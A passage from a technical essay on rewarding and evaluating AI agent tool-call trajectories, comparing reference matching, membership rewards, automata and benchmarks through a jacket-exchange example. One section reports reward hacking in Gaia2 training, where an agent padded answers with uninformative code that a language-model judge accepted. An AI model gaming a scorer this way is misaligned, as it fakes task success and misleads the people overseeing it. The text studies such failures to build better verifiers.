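| No argument values | +1.6 | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| Budget equal to the reference's length | −6.6 | −3.1 | +0.4 |

In the last row, the agent got no slack, so every call beyond the reference's count was penalized, and two of the three scores were lower than with no penalty. That fits the idea that some extra calls are useful and that training an agent to match the reference's length suppresses them.

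The evidence isn't strong, though. In a separate check, Abdelaziz and colleagues generated the training data with a different language model, and Qwen3-4B's score on the Berkeley tasks fell by 6.4 points. They describe the results of that check as within noise. If a change of 6.4 points can be noise, the 6.6 points in the last row could be too.

### How often answers and references disagree

The jacket runs show what can go wrong, and *AD-Bench* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often it does. It contains 225 questions from users of a real advertising platform, such as whether last week's costs went up. An expert solved each one, and the shortest expert solution became the reference. An LLM judge decided separately whether an agent's answer was correct and whether its run covered the reference. A run covered the reference if it called the required tools in a valid order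 with the key arguments right.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, covered the reference on 82.7% of the questions and answered 76.9% correctly on the first attempt. So on at least 5.8% of the questions, or about 13, it followed the expected path and still gave a wrong answer, much like the agent in run E. The true number may be higher, because any correct answers reached by other paths would offset these failures in the averages. On the hardest questions, the model covered the reference 69.9% of the time and answered correctly on the first attempt 61.4% of the time.

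Across ten models, coverage and correctness had a correlation of 0.994. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that coverage is a proxy for quality. It does suggest that coverage can be used to rank models, but it doesn't show that the two verdicts agree on individual runs, which training depends on. A scorer that wrongly rejected one correct run in ten from every model would barely change the ranking. The verdicts may also influence each other, since the judge gives both in one response under the error-analysis prompt.

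DeepSeek-V4 fits the pattern less well. It answered 55.4% of the hardest questions correctly on the first attempt but got 73.5% right at least once in three attempts, the highest figure of any model. Hu and colleagues attribute this to valid routes that didn't follow the reference. A reward for coverage would have discouraged those routes.

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores agents on 5,670 queries with 1,228 tools. Each query needs either a chain of dependent tool calls or a set of independent ones. The benchmark reports whether the tool names exactly match the reference, what share of the reference's tools the run includes, whether the arguments match, and whether the final answer is correct. An LLM judge also rates how well the run could solve the query.

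Tool-match scores and answer accuracy were similar when the queries explicitly named the needed information. Claude 4 matched the reference's tools exactly on 84.6% of the queries with independent calls and answered 90.5% correctly. The scores differed more when the same requests were phrased in indirect, everyday language. GPT-5 mini included 58.9% of the reference's tools on average but matched the full list on only 15.5% of the queries, and it answered 38.0% correctly. It therefore answered at least 22.5% of the queries correctly with a tool list that didn't match the reference.

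Some of those answers may not have deserved credit. He and colleagues point out that a model can call the wrong tools and still answer from what it learned in training. They had removed duplicate tools, keeping one flight search where there had been several, so that a single reference would be a fair standard. This makes the exact-match score more reliable within the benchmark, but it tells us less about systems with overlapping tools, such as the shop in the jacket task, which has two ways to find a customer.

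### When matching is the right test

People keep using matching partly for practical reasons. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same run the same score, whereas an LLM judge needs another model call and may score the same run differently each time. Matching can also score every step, so a training method can reward a good lookup even if the agent later makes a mistake. *SWE-RL* rewarded similarity to a reference, which made it possible to train on software projects that the researchers had no practical way to run.

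A recorded solution can also be rerun to update the correct answer. The correct answers in *AD-Bench* change whenever the advertising data change, so Hu and colleagues rerun the expert's tool calls before they score the agent. The agent can reach the updated answer by any sequence of steps.

In some tasks, the user wants a particular procedure followed. LangChain recommends strict matching when an agent must look up a policy before it authorises an action, and run C shows why someone might want that. But strict matching against A enforces more than the shop's rule. It also requires the email search and requires the order lookup to come before the stock lookup, and the shop doesn't care about either. If the shop had a script that fixed every step, as a bank might for closing an account, strict matching would be the right test and run B would be wrong by definition.

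Strict matching also makes sense for flagging changes in an agent's behavior. LangChain notes that a small change to an agent's instructions can alter its whole course of action. A developer who reruns a few recorded tasks after each change will see at once where the calls differ. If run B is flagged, the developer can check it and accept it.

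## What scoring membership in an acceptable set means

A developer who checks run B and accepts it can store it with run A and let later runs match either one. Doing this for every correct run would produce the task's acceptable set. But the jacket task has infinitely many correct runs, so the developer needs a rule, rather than a list, to decide which runs belong.

### The membership reward

Let $S$ be the acceptable set of a task. The membership reward of a run $\tau$ is

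$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau \in S \\ 0 & \text{if } \tau \notin S \end{cases}$$

Strict matching is the special case in which $S$ contains only run A. Any program that returns yes or no for each run defines a set, so a short rule can cover infinitely many runs. For the calls in the jacket task, three conditions are enough:

- The agent identifies the customer, with either search, before it does anything else.
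- It looks up the order, the stock and the policy at least once each before the exchange.
- The exchange is its only write, and it swaps the blue jacket for the green one.

Extra reads don't affect the score. Runs A, B, E and F meet all three conditions and score 1, while C and D score 0. The average is 2/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.47, so the passing runs get an advantage of +0.71 and the failing runs get −1.41. E passes even though its reply is faulty, because the rule covers only calls.

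Under strict matching, B and F had an advantage of −0.71. Adding up the advantages for each choice, as before, now gives +1.41 for reading the policy before the exchange and −1.41 for skipping it, twice as much as under strict matching. The false promise of a refund still gets +0.71. The email search totals −0.71 and the name search +0.71, but only because both failed runs happened to use email. Over many groups, failed runs would use both searches and this effect would average out.

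### Why distance to the nearest reference is different

Another way to use several references is to score a run by its similarity to the closest one. With a list of references $G$ and a similarity score $s$ between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$R_{\text{near}}(\tau) = \max_{g \in G} s(\tau, g)$$

Suppose $G$ holds the twelve correct sequences without repeated calls, and $s$ is the sequence similarity from the previous section. B's score rises from 0.40 to 1. But C still gets 0.89 and D gets 0.80, so both wrong runs score higher than F, which is correct but gets 0.71.

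Adding F's sequence to the list would fix F's score, but D's near miss would still earn most of the reward. A run of $n$ calls with one wrong call scores $1 - 1/n$, so the penalty for exchanging the wrong item shrinks as the task gets longer. A new reference can also raise the score of every wrong run that resembles it, whereas with a membership reward, adding a run to the set changes only that run's score.

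In a group with several fully correct runs, near misses usually get negative advantages under either reward. The two rewards differ more when every run is wrong. If three runs order the black jacket, as D does, and one skips the policy, as C does, nearest-reference similarity gives the run that skips the policy an advantage of +1.73. The membership reward gives all four runs 0, so the model learns nothing from them.

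### False rejection and false acceptance

In practice a scorer uses a written set $\hat{S}$, which may differ from the true acceptable set $S$. A run in $S$ but not in $\hat{S}$ is a false rejection, and a run in $\hat{S}$ but not in $S$ is a false acceptance. The next table lists written sets for the jacket task from narrowest to widest. Each set contains the one above it, and membership depends only on a run's calls.

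| Written set | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| A's calls exactly | B, F | E |
| The twelve correct sequences without repeats | F | E |
| The same, with any extra reads | none | E |
| Any run whose only write is the right exchange | none | C, E |
| Any run with one exchange | none | C, D, E |

Widening a set can't create a false rejection or remove a false acceptance. If every run it adds is acceptable, it can reduce false rejections without adding false acceptances. The third row appears to do this on these six runs, but it also accepts a run outside the six that opens a stranger's file. To exclude E, the scorer also has to check the reply.

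The two errors have different effects in training. If they were random, with a scorer rejecting each acceptable run with probability $\alpha$ and accepting each unacceptable one with probability $\beta$, acceptable runs would earn $1-\alpha$ on average and unacceptable ones $\beta$. Training would then still favor acceptable runs on average as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1. But with a written set, the same errors recur every time. As with strict matching, leaving out the name search trains the agent to use email, which usually does little harm. A false acceptance is more dangerous because the agent can earn the full reward without doing the task, and if the unacceptable run is easier to produce, training will make it common.

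### What a yes-or-no reward leaves out

Keeping the set small helps avoid false acceptances, but it can also reject correct runs and leave more groups without any reward. When every run in a group fails, all advantages are zero. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ runs contains no success with probability $(1-p)^G$. For $p = 1\%$, this happens in 96% of groups of four and 53% of groups of 64. If the scorer also wrongly rejects half of the correct runs, 73% of the groups of 64 contain no reward. Wider sets therefore help most on hard tasks, where the model rarely succeeds.

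The membership reward doesn't rank the runs in the set either. F, with nine calls, gets the same reward as A, with five, so a developer who wants shorter runs has to add another term to the reward.

Nor does the reward ensure that the agent keeps using the variety in the set. An agent that always produces run A and one that mixes all twelve sequences both earn an average of 1. Training can even reduce the variety. In a simple model of a policy, each kind of run $i$ has an adjustable score, and its probability $p_i$ is proportional to the exponential of that score. One step of basic reinforcement learning then changes the score in proportion to

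$$p_i\,(R_i - \bar{R})$$

where $R_i$ is that kind of run's reward and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward. Suppose the agent succeeds with an email search 60% of the time, succeeds with a name search 10% of the time and fails otherwise. The average reward is 0.7, so the changes are in the ratio 0.18 to 0.03 and the email search pulls further ahead, although both routes earn 1. The pull fades as the failures disappear, since $\bar{R}$ approaches 1. By then, the agent may seldom search by name.

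### Sets that step-by-step rewards can't express

The membership reward scores a whole run, but textbook reinforcement learning rewards the agent after each step. This per-step reward is called a Markov reward because it depends only on the current state of the environment, the action and sometimes the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues showed that some sets of acceptable behavior can't be turned into a Markov reward.

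They describe behavior by a policy, a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state. A set of acceptable policies is any non-empty subset $\Pi_G$ of these rules. Let $V^\pi$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from the starting state, with later rewards possibly discounted. A reward function can express the set in two ways:

- In the equal version, all acceptable policies have the same value and every other policy has a lower one.
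- In the range version, the acceptable policies may differ in value, but each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

The counterexample has two states and two actions. A policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. The acceptable set is therefore $\{\pi_{12}, \pi_{21}\}$, where the first subscript is the action taken in the first state and the second subscript is the action taken in the second.

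The argument is easiest to see if the agent passes through each state once whatever it does. The value of a policy is then a reward for its action in the first state plus a reward for its action in the second. Both pairs of policies contain each of these four rewards exactly once, so

$$V^{\pi_{12}} + V^{\pi_{21}} = V^{\pi_{11}} + V^{\pi_{22}}$$

If $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ both have the highest possible value, $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ must have it too, because neither can be higher and their values have the same sum as the first two. The range version also fails, because two policies can't both have higher values than two others if the two pairs have the same sum. A reward on the whole run avoids this problem because it doesn't have to split into a part for each step. It can be 1 when the two actions differ and 0 when they match.

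In a second example from Abel and colleagues, an agent on a grid gets the ordinary-sounding instruction to always move in the same direction. Four policies satisfy it, one for each direction, but no Markov reward based on the agent's position can make exactly those four the best.

The jacket task has a similar problem if the reward depends only on the shop's records and the current call. Looking up the policy doesn't change the records, so the exchange gets the same reward in run C as in run A. The designer could reward the policy lookup separately. But without discounting, an agent that reads the policy after the exchange would get the same total reward as one that reads it before.

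These failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked each set with an algorithm that either builds a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. Almost every setting they tried produced some sets that no Markov reward could express. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, although the researchers caution that such trends may be specific to their environments. If the pattern holds more widely, it's a problem for agent tasks, where correct runs can differ a lot.

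Reward machines and multidimensional rewards are alternatives to scoring the whole run. A reward machine pairs the reward with a small automaton that remembers relevant events, such as whether the agent has read the policy document. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering of policies that reward machines can express but Markov rewards can't. A multidimensional reward uses several numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some such reward characterizes it.

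A whole-run reward has limits too. No score based on runs can distinguish two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches, because their runs are identical. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses this case. An agent that would mishandle an out-of-stock jacket looks perfect as long as green jackets are in stock, and only a different task can reveal the problem. Abel and colleagues excluded history-based rewards from their study partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length that learning from such rewards may be impractical.

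### Defining a task by tests on runs

Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, define a task directly by whole-run tests. A pass-fail test $z_i$ takes a run and returns 1 or 0. With $m$ tests, the acceptable set is

$$S = \{\tau : z_1(\tau) = z_2(\tau) = \dots = z_m(\tau) = 1\}$$

The three conditions for the jacket task are tests of this kind. A designer can add or tighten one without changing the others, and doesn't have to decide how many points a policy lookup is worth compared with a correct exchange.

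To deal with the missing signal when every run fails, they add indicative tests, which return a number. In the jacket task, one could count how many of the three required lookups came before the exchange. These tests guide learning but don't change which runs are acceptable. A neural network combines their results into a score for the run. It learns from pairs of runs, with a heuristic deciding which run in each pair is closer to the acceptable set. The distance from a run to the set is the distance to its nearest member:

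$$d(\tau, S) = \min_{\tau' \in S} d(\tau, \tau')$$

So this method uses distance after all, but only as a training aid. The pass-fail tests still define success.

Yu, Wu and Ke support the method with a theorem about maximum-entropy training, which rewards the agent for keeping its behavior varied as well as for scoring highly. In their formulation, an update turns the old probability of a run, $\pi_1(\tau)$, into

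$$\pi_2(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_1(\tau)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(\tau)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight on variety and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The theorem says that if a run closer to $S$ never scores lower than one farther away, the new policy is closer than the old one to the policies that always pass. As stated, this is too strong. A score that is the same for every run also meets the condition, and it leaves the policy unchanged.

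Under the formula, a membership reward multiplies the probability of every acceptable run by the same factor. If the agent succeeds six times as often by email as by name, the ratio stays at six to one. The basic update from earlier would increase that ratio, so whether a membership reward preserves variety depends on the training method. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the model also helps preserve variety, but a weak penalty may not be enough.

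For training, Yu, Wu and Ke split the learned score into rewards for single steps, which brings back the problem that Abel and colleagues described. In the two-state example, the four possible runs should score 0, 1, 1 and 0. If all four are equally common, the best-fitting step rewards give every run a score of 0.5.

On a standard collection of simulated robot-control tasks, the method matched or beat rewards that experts had designed by hand. This is encouraging for using tests to define tasks, but distance may guide agents less well than it guides robots. A small change in a robot's movement usually has a small effect, but runs A and D differ by a single item number, and one of them sends the wrong jacket.

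### Listing every valid path

Designers of benchmarks for language-model agents have mostly written their acceptable sets by hand. Yu and colleagues come closest to listing the whole set in *Multi-Mission Tool Bench*. They identify by hand which tools need other tools' results, and a program then generates every order that respects those dependencies, including orders with simultaneous calls.

Their four-tool example is a request for a presentation about the year's most popular film. The agent has to create the presentation, get the film ranking, look up the film's details and turn them into slides. The details need the ranking, and the slides need both the details and the presentation. That leaves five paths:

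- create, ranking, details, slides
- ranking, create, details, slides
- ranking, details, create, slides
- create and ranking together, details, slides
- ranking, create and details together, slides

The program stores the paths as a tree whose branches are the calls the agent could make next. If the agent starts with the ranking, the program cuts the two paths that start differently and keeps three. If the agent then creates the presentation on its own, only one path remains. A call that fits no remaining branch ends the attempt as a failure.

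For the jacket task with an email search, this method would produce 13 paths, since the three lookups can run one at a time, in pairs or all together. It would accept the calls in A and E. It would reject B unless the annotator had listed the name search as an alternative. It would also reject F, because the program stops building a path once it has as many calls as the annotated answer, so one harmless repeat is enough to fail a run. The list grows from 13 paths for three independent lookups to 541 for five and over 100 million for ten.

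On tasks that mix sequential and simultaneous calls, GPT-4o had the best score in the main comparison, at 23.81%. Across the benchmark, 83.33% of the errors made by OpenAI's o1 model were in the choice of tool rather than in the arguments. Choosing a valid tool that the annotators hadn't thought of would count as one of these errors, so we can't tell from the figures alone how much of the failure is due to the agent.

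### Required, optional and forbidden calls

A developer can avoid the long list by describing the pattern that all its paths share. Apple's *TrajectoryExpectation*, part of the Evaluations framework for its version 27 systems, lets app developers write down three kinds of expectation. Ordered calls must occur in a given sequence, unordered calls must occur at some point, and disallowed calls must not occur. Inside the ordered sequence, a group marked `anyOrder` can run in any order. For the jacket task, a developer might write:

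```swift
TrajectoryExpectation(ordered: [
    ToolExpectation("findCustomerByEmail"),
    .anyOrder([
        ToolExpectation("getOrder"),
        ToolExpectation("getStock"),
        ToolExpectation("getPolicy"),
    ]),
    ToolExpectation("exchangeItem"),
], allowsAdditionalToolCalls: true)
```

These lines cover all six orders of the lookups, and the last line allows extra calls like those in F. The pattern rejects C, which never calls `getPolicy`. As written, it accepts D because it checks only tool names. The developer can also require an exact value for an argument, such as the new item number.

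Run B still fails because none of the three kinds of expectation means "either of these two tools". The developer could write a second pattern for the name search and accept a run that fits either pattern. Dropping the customer search from the pattern would be quicker, but then the pattern would no longer check that the agent had identified anyone. The switch for additional calls must be on for F to pass, but that also lets in calls that nobody foresaw, unless the developer uses the version of the pattern that lists disallowed tools.

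*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) describes events in the run, not only calls. A milestone is an event that must happen, such as a particular call or a change in a database. A minefield is an event that must not happen. In one scenario, a user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The four milestones are turning the service on, searching for the contact, calling the message tool with the right arguments, and having the right message in the database. The agent can turn on the service and search for the contact in either order, but it must do both before sending the message. If it tries to send the message, gets an error, turns on the service and tries again, the failed attempt doesn't prevent it from meeting the milestones.

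Each milestone gets a similarity score between 0 and 1 for how well some moment in the run fits it. The program looks for the assignment of moments to milestones that respects the required order and has the highest average, $\text{score}_{M+}$. With $\text{score}_{M-}$ as the same measure for the minefields, the final score is

$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{M+} \times \mathbb{I}(\text{score}_{M-} = 0)$$

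where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Even a partial match with a minefield reduces the whole run to 0. Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for impossible tasks. In one example, the agent has no way to find out the current time, so any call to the tool that calculates time differences must contain an invented value, and the minefield catches it.

Milestones alone give a graded score, so they don't settle which runs are acceptable. Later researchers have added a cutoff. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows an earlier study in counting a ToolSandbox run as a success when it scores above 0.55. If the jacket task had one milestone for each of its five required calls, C and D would each score at least 0.8 and count as successes. A minefield for any exchange except the green jacket would reduce D's score to 0. C would keep its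 0.8 because its fault is an omission. Requiring a full score would reject C, but it would also reject good runs with different wording, because milestones that compare free text rarely match perfectly.

### Checking only the actions that change something

Extra reads cause false rejections in several of these schemes. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, avoid this by leaving reads out of the check. Their benchmark simulates a smartphone with twelve apps and 101 tools. For each scenario, human annotators draw a graph of the writes that the task needs, with arrows for the ones that depend on each other. The verifier then works as follows:

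1. It counts the agent's calls to each write tool. The counts must equal those in the graph.
2. It takes the writes in the graph one by one, in an order that respects the arrows, and looks for a matching write in the run. Arguments such as an email's ID must be identical. A language model compares flexible ones, such as the text of a message.
3. It checks that everything the write depends on has already matched an earlier write in the run.
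4. If the scenario sets a time for the write, it checks that the agent acted no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

The run passes if every write in the graph has a match. The program doesn't have to list the possible orders, and the agent can explore freely. Froger and colleagues could also add random tool failures and irrelevant events to existing scenarios without annotating them again.

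They tested the verifier on 450 human-labeled runs and compared it with a language model that received the agent's actions and all the criteria and judged the run on its own.

| Scorer | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Precision here is the share of accepted runs that were acceptable, and recall is the share of acceptable runs that the scorer accepted. The verifier therefore rejected about 5% of the acceptable runs, and about 1% of the runs it accepted were unacceptable. The figures imply that roughly a third of the 450 runs were acceptable, and that the language model on its own accepted about a third of the unacceptable ones. When Froger and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the text comparisons, recall fell to 0.89, possibly because they had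 adjusted the instructions for a Llama model.

The true rate of false rejections may be higher. The labels recorded which verdict the verifier was expected to return, so the test may not count mistakes in the annotated graph. The verifier treats no two writes as equivalent. If the graph specifies contacting someone through the Chats app and the agent uses the Messages app, the run fails. The annotators try to prevent this by wording each task so precisely that only one set of writes fits, which makes the tasks less like ordinary requests.

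Ignoring reads leads to false acceptances as well. In the jacket task, the only writes are the exchange and the reply, which Gaia2 treats as a write. E would probably fail, since the language model would compare E's reply with the expected one. But C would pass, so the agent would no longer learn from the reward to read the policy. An annotator could make C fail by treating the policy lookup as a write. But the number of writes has to match the reference, so F would also fail because it reads the policy twice.

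The verifier is also strict about corrected mistakes. An agent that puts a calendar event in the wrong place and then moves it has made an extra write. Froger and colleagues see distinguishing such a run from a clean one as a safety advantage.

With the verifier as its training reward, the agent found a false acceptance that the designers hadn't foreseen. In search scenarios, the only write is the final answer. The agent learned to fill its answer with increasingly complex code that told the user nothing, and the language model that compared the texts accepted it. An extra check on the answer's style stopped the exploit. The verifier's high precision on the labeled runs didn't guarantee the same precision during training, because training changed the kinds of runs it had to judge.

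### Valid paths as an automaton

To require a read without forbidding its repetition, the scorer has to track which calls the agent has already made. It can do this with a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each permitted call. For the jacket task, ten states are enough: one before the agent has identified the customer, eight for the possible combinations of completed lookups, and one after the exchange. Either customer search moves the automaton out of the first state. After that, a new lookup moves it to a new state, and a repeated lookup leaves the state unchanged. The table permits the exchange for a green jacket only when all three lookups are complete. It describes the same infinite set as the three conditions at the start of the section, except for trajectories containing other reads that the author forgot to permit. The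 automaton accepts A, B, E and F and rejects C and D.

Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025), in *CORE*, built automata like this for 14 simulated worlds, including a smart home, a farm robot and a legal-compliance office, with about ten tasks each. They checked each task's automaton by hand. A call that the table doesn't permit in the current state counts as harmful, but it leaves the automaton in the same state, so the agent can still finish the task.

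One of their tasks is close to run C. The agent has to check whether a certain policy is part of the terms of service and, if so, enforce it. An agent that enforces the policy without checking still reaches the right final state, so it passes a final-state check, but the automaton records a harmful call. Across the legal-compliance world, every run passed the final-state check, but the average path score was only 0.41.

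That path score, however, measures distance and not membership. Michelakis and colleagues remove the harmless repeats from a run $x$, compare it with each shortest valid path $y$, and keep the highest value of

$$1 - \frac{2\,\text{LD}(x, y)}{|x| + |y| + \text{LD}(x, y)}$$

where $\text{LD}$ is the number of calls that one must insert, delete or replace to turn $x$ into $y$, and $|x|$ and $|y|$ are the lengths. F now scores 1, because its repeats are gone. But C still scores 0.80 and D 0.82. In one of their own examples, a robot arm picks up a box without first opening its gripper and scores 0.83. For a developer trying to find out how an agent fails, this is useful information. A membership reward would give the same run 0.

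Whoever writes the automaton also has to think of every permissible call. Michelakis and colleagues treat anything missing from the table as harmful, so an automaton that leaves out the name search would record B's first call as harmful, although the call does no damage. This may account for part of the low scores. They also say the method can't easily express effects such as fine timing within a call or continuous movement, and that environments with random outcomes may need scores averaged over many runs.

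### The work of writing sets

All of these methods require someone to know the acceptable runs before the agent tries the task. For ToolSandbox, two experts wrote all 1,032 scenarios. One created each scenario, and the other played the agent to test the scenario's milestones and minefields. They limited the benchmark to 34 tools partly to keep this work manageable. Gaia2's scenarios went through several rounds of validation by independent annotators, even though a special editor made annotation about five times faster. *GroundEval* (2026) checks runs against written rules about what the agent could have known and done at each point, and it lists reducing the effort of writing those rules as future work.

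The set also needs maintenance. If the shop adds a way to find customers by phone number, correct runs that use it will fail until someone updates every affected task. A set that ignores reads would need no change, but it would also keep accepting run C. Developers can reduce some of this work by inferring the set from recorded successful runs, if they can tell which of those runs were really correct.

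## Learning the acceptable set from successful runs

Suppose the shop has recorded runs A, B and F and knows that all three are correct. A method that learns the acceptable set looks for a rule that accepts these three and other correct runs that nobody has recorded.

### Merging runs into a tree

A prefix tree acceptor stores the opening steps that runs share as a single path. A program builds the tree by adding one run at a time, following the existing path while the steps match and starting a branch at the first step that differs. The finished tree accepts any run that follows a path from the start to a point where a recorded run ended.

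```
start
├─ email ─ order ─ stock ─ policy ─┬─ exchange ─ reply                                    (A)
│                                  └─ order ─ stock ─ order ─ policy ─ exchange ─ reply   (F)
└─ name ─ policy ─ stock ─ order ─ exchange ─ reply                                       (B)
```

This tree accepts only A, B and F, so it is just a more compact list of them. An agent that searches by name and then reads the order, the stock and the policy leaves the tree at its second step, even though the run is correct. To accept such runs, the program has to merge some points in the tree, so that a run can start on one path and continue on another.

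### Joining points that end in the same call

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, join all the points that the agent reaches by the same kind of action. This turns the tree into a finite automaton with one state for each kind of action, plus a start state. A run can move from one action to another if some recorded run did. (They also drop most moves that occur only once in the records. That makes sense with thousands of runs but not with three, so the jacket example leaves it out.)

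For A, B and F, the automaton has eight states. It accepts some correct runs that nobody recorded, such as email, order, policy, stock, order, exchange. It also accepts an incorrect run: email, order, exchange. In B, the exchange came straight after the order lookup, but by then the agent had read everything else. The automaton's state records only the last call, so it can't check whether the agent has done that reading.

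It also makes the opposite mistake, rejecting the correct run that starts with a name search followed by the order lookup, because those two calls were never adjacent in the records. It rejects C too, but only because no recorded run made the exchange straight after a stock lookup. It would accept C if the records included one more correct run whose last lookup before the exchange was the stock lookup.

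Cho and colleagues built automata like this from twelve public collections of agent runs and got between 7 and 43 states. On runs not used to build them, the automata could follow at least 99.7% of the steps on average. On the eight collections of real runs with usable success labels, they rejected every random sequence of actions and at least 99.9% of real sequences with the steps shuffled. They were weakest at detecting a missing step, which is the fault in run C. Depending on the collection, they rejected between 61% and 98% of runs with one action deleted.

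Cho and colleagues built these automata from both successful and failed runs, so the automata describe what agents do rather than what they should do. In one collection, only 13.4% of the runs had succeeded. How closely a run fitted the automaton did not predict whether it had succeeded. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was about 0.50, no better than guessing. A classifier that also used measurements such as how often the run visited each state reached an AUROC of up to 0.94, but it needed labeled examples of both successes and failures.

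Learning from correct runs alone is hard. Cho and colleagues cite Gold's 1967 theorem, which implies that examples of a set's members are not, in general, enough to identify the set. If the learner's guess is too broad, no correct run will contradict it.

What they can guarantee is narrower: with enough runs, the automaton will contain every move that agents make. If there are $r$ different moves and each occurs in a run with probability at least $p$, the chance of missing any of them is at most $\delta$ after

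$$N \ge \frac{1}{p}\,\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

independent runs. For 51 moves, $p = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, that comes to about 693 runs.

### States that every successful run crosses

Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, work with far fewer runs. They don't try to observe every possible move, only to find the states that no successful run skips. Their agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, so a state is a screenshot. The method has five steps:

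1. Collect 2 to 10 runs known to be correct and turn each into a chain of screenshots, linked by the agent's actions.
2. Decide which screenshots show the same state. Fast visual measures, such as the share of pixels that changed, settle the clear cases. A language model settles the rest by judging whether the differences matter. A new timestamp doesn't matter, but a different error message does.
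3. Merge the chains into one graph in which equivalent screenshots become a single state. Paths can now split and rejoin.
4. Find the dominators of the successful final state. State $d$ dominates state $s$ if every path from the start to $s$ passes through $d$. The program works backward from the end to the start, keeps the dominators as essential states and treats everything else as optional.
5. Check whether a new run visits the essential states in order and ends in the right final state. Other states may come in between.

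In their example, an agent opens the code editor VS Code and searches for text. A loading screen appears in two of the three recorded runs, but the third bypasses it, so it is optional. The start menu, the launch, the main window, the search dialog and the results are essential because they lie on every path, so a run that skips one of them fails. The program reports the share of essential states that the run visited and normally requires 100%.

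On the jacket task, the method's result depends on what counts as a state. If each kind of call is a state, the merged graph has the same moves as the automaton above. One path reaches the exchange through the name search and the policy lookup, and another through the email search and the order lookup. The two paths share no call before the exchange, so none of the searches or lookups is essential, and C passes.

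Now suppose a state is the information the agent has gathered so far. A, B and F all pass through "customer identified" and "order, stock and policy all read", so both states become essential and C fails.

All four methods learned from runs A, B and F, and they all accept those runs. The next table shows their results on the other three runs and on two new ones.

| Method | C | D | E | New correct run: name, order, stock, policy, exchange | New faulty run: email, order, exchange |
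|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tree | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Automaton, joined by last call | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Essential states, one per call | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Essential states, by information gathered | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects |

D and E fail only if the program compares the item exchanged and the content of the reply.

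The last row has no errors, and used as a membership reward it would give A, B and F an advantage of +1 and the others −1. But it works because someone defined state so that reading the policy changes it, and that person already knew much of what the method was supposed to learn. Correct runs can show which steps are optional but not which are forbidden. Because extra states are always allowed, even this version would accept a run in which the agent opened a stranger's file between two essential states.

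### A test with 28 runs

Sharma and colleagues tested their method on one synthetic scenario. They wrote a VS Code extension and had an agent use it on a machine where it was installed. To simulate a bug, they ran the agent on a second machine without the extension. They used three correct runs as training data. Of the other 25 runs, 11 passed and 14 failed. The simulated bug caused 11 of the failures, and the agent's own mistakes caused the other three.

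The method judged all 25 runs correctly. Sharma and colleagues report an accuracy of 82.2% for the agent's own reports of whether it had succeeded. It's hard to see how that figure comes from these 25 runs, since 20 correct reports would be 80% and 21 would be 84%. They also list only two wrong reports, which would be 92%. These discrepancies make the comparison less certain.

A perfect score on so few runs is also weak evidence that the method rarely makes mistakes. If the 11 passing runs were independent, a method that wrongly rejects up to 24% of correct runs could still get all of them right at least 5% of the time. The test was probably easy too, because the failing machine lacked the feature that the task was about. The method was less accurate at explaining failures. It correctly attributed 8 of the 11 bugs to the product, but only one of the three agent mistakes to the agent.

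Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario is synthetic, that some categories contain a single run, and that results for screen-based agents may not carry over to other kinds of agents. An agent like the one in the jacket task has no screenshots, so its states would have to come from tool responses or database contents, an approach they haven't tested. They leave a large study to future work.

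### How many runs are enough

With only a few training runs, an optional state can look essential by coincidence. Suppose a loading screen appears in 80% of correct runs. The probability that it appears in every training run is $0.8^3 = 0.51$ with three runs and $0.8^{10} = 0.11$ with ten. If it appears in all of them, the method would treat it as essential and reject the 20% of correct runs that don't show it.

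The problem is worse when a task has several optional states. If there are five, each independently present in 80% of correct runs, the probability that at least one appears in every training run and so looks essential is 0.97 after three runs and 0.43 after ten.

More runs help with this but increase the chance of including a bad one. If run C is recorded as a success, the acceptable set will include a path that skips the policy lookup, making the lookup optional for every later run. The table compares the two risks, assuming that one recorded "success" in ten skips a required step.

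| Training runs | An optional state (80% of correct runs) looks essential | At least one training run skips a required step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

A program could tolerate a few bad runs by calling a state essential if, say, 95% of the recorded runs visit it. That threshold is only meaningful with more than ten runs, and it would wrongly label an optional state essential if nearly every run visits it. Checking the training runs by hand is safer and takes little effort for three to ten runs.

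### Merged references for coding agents

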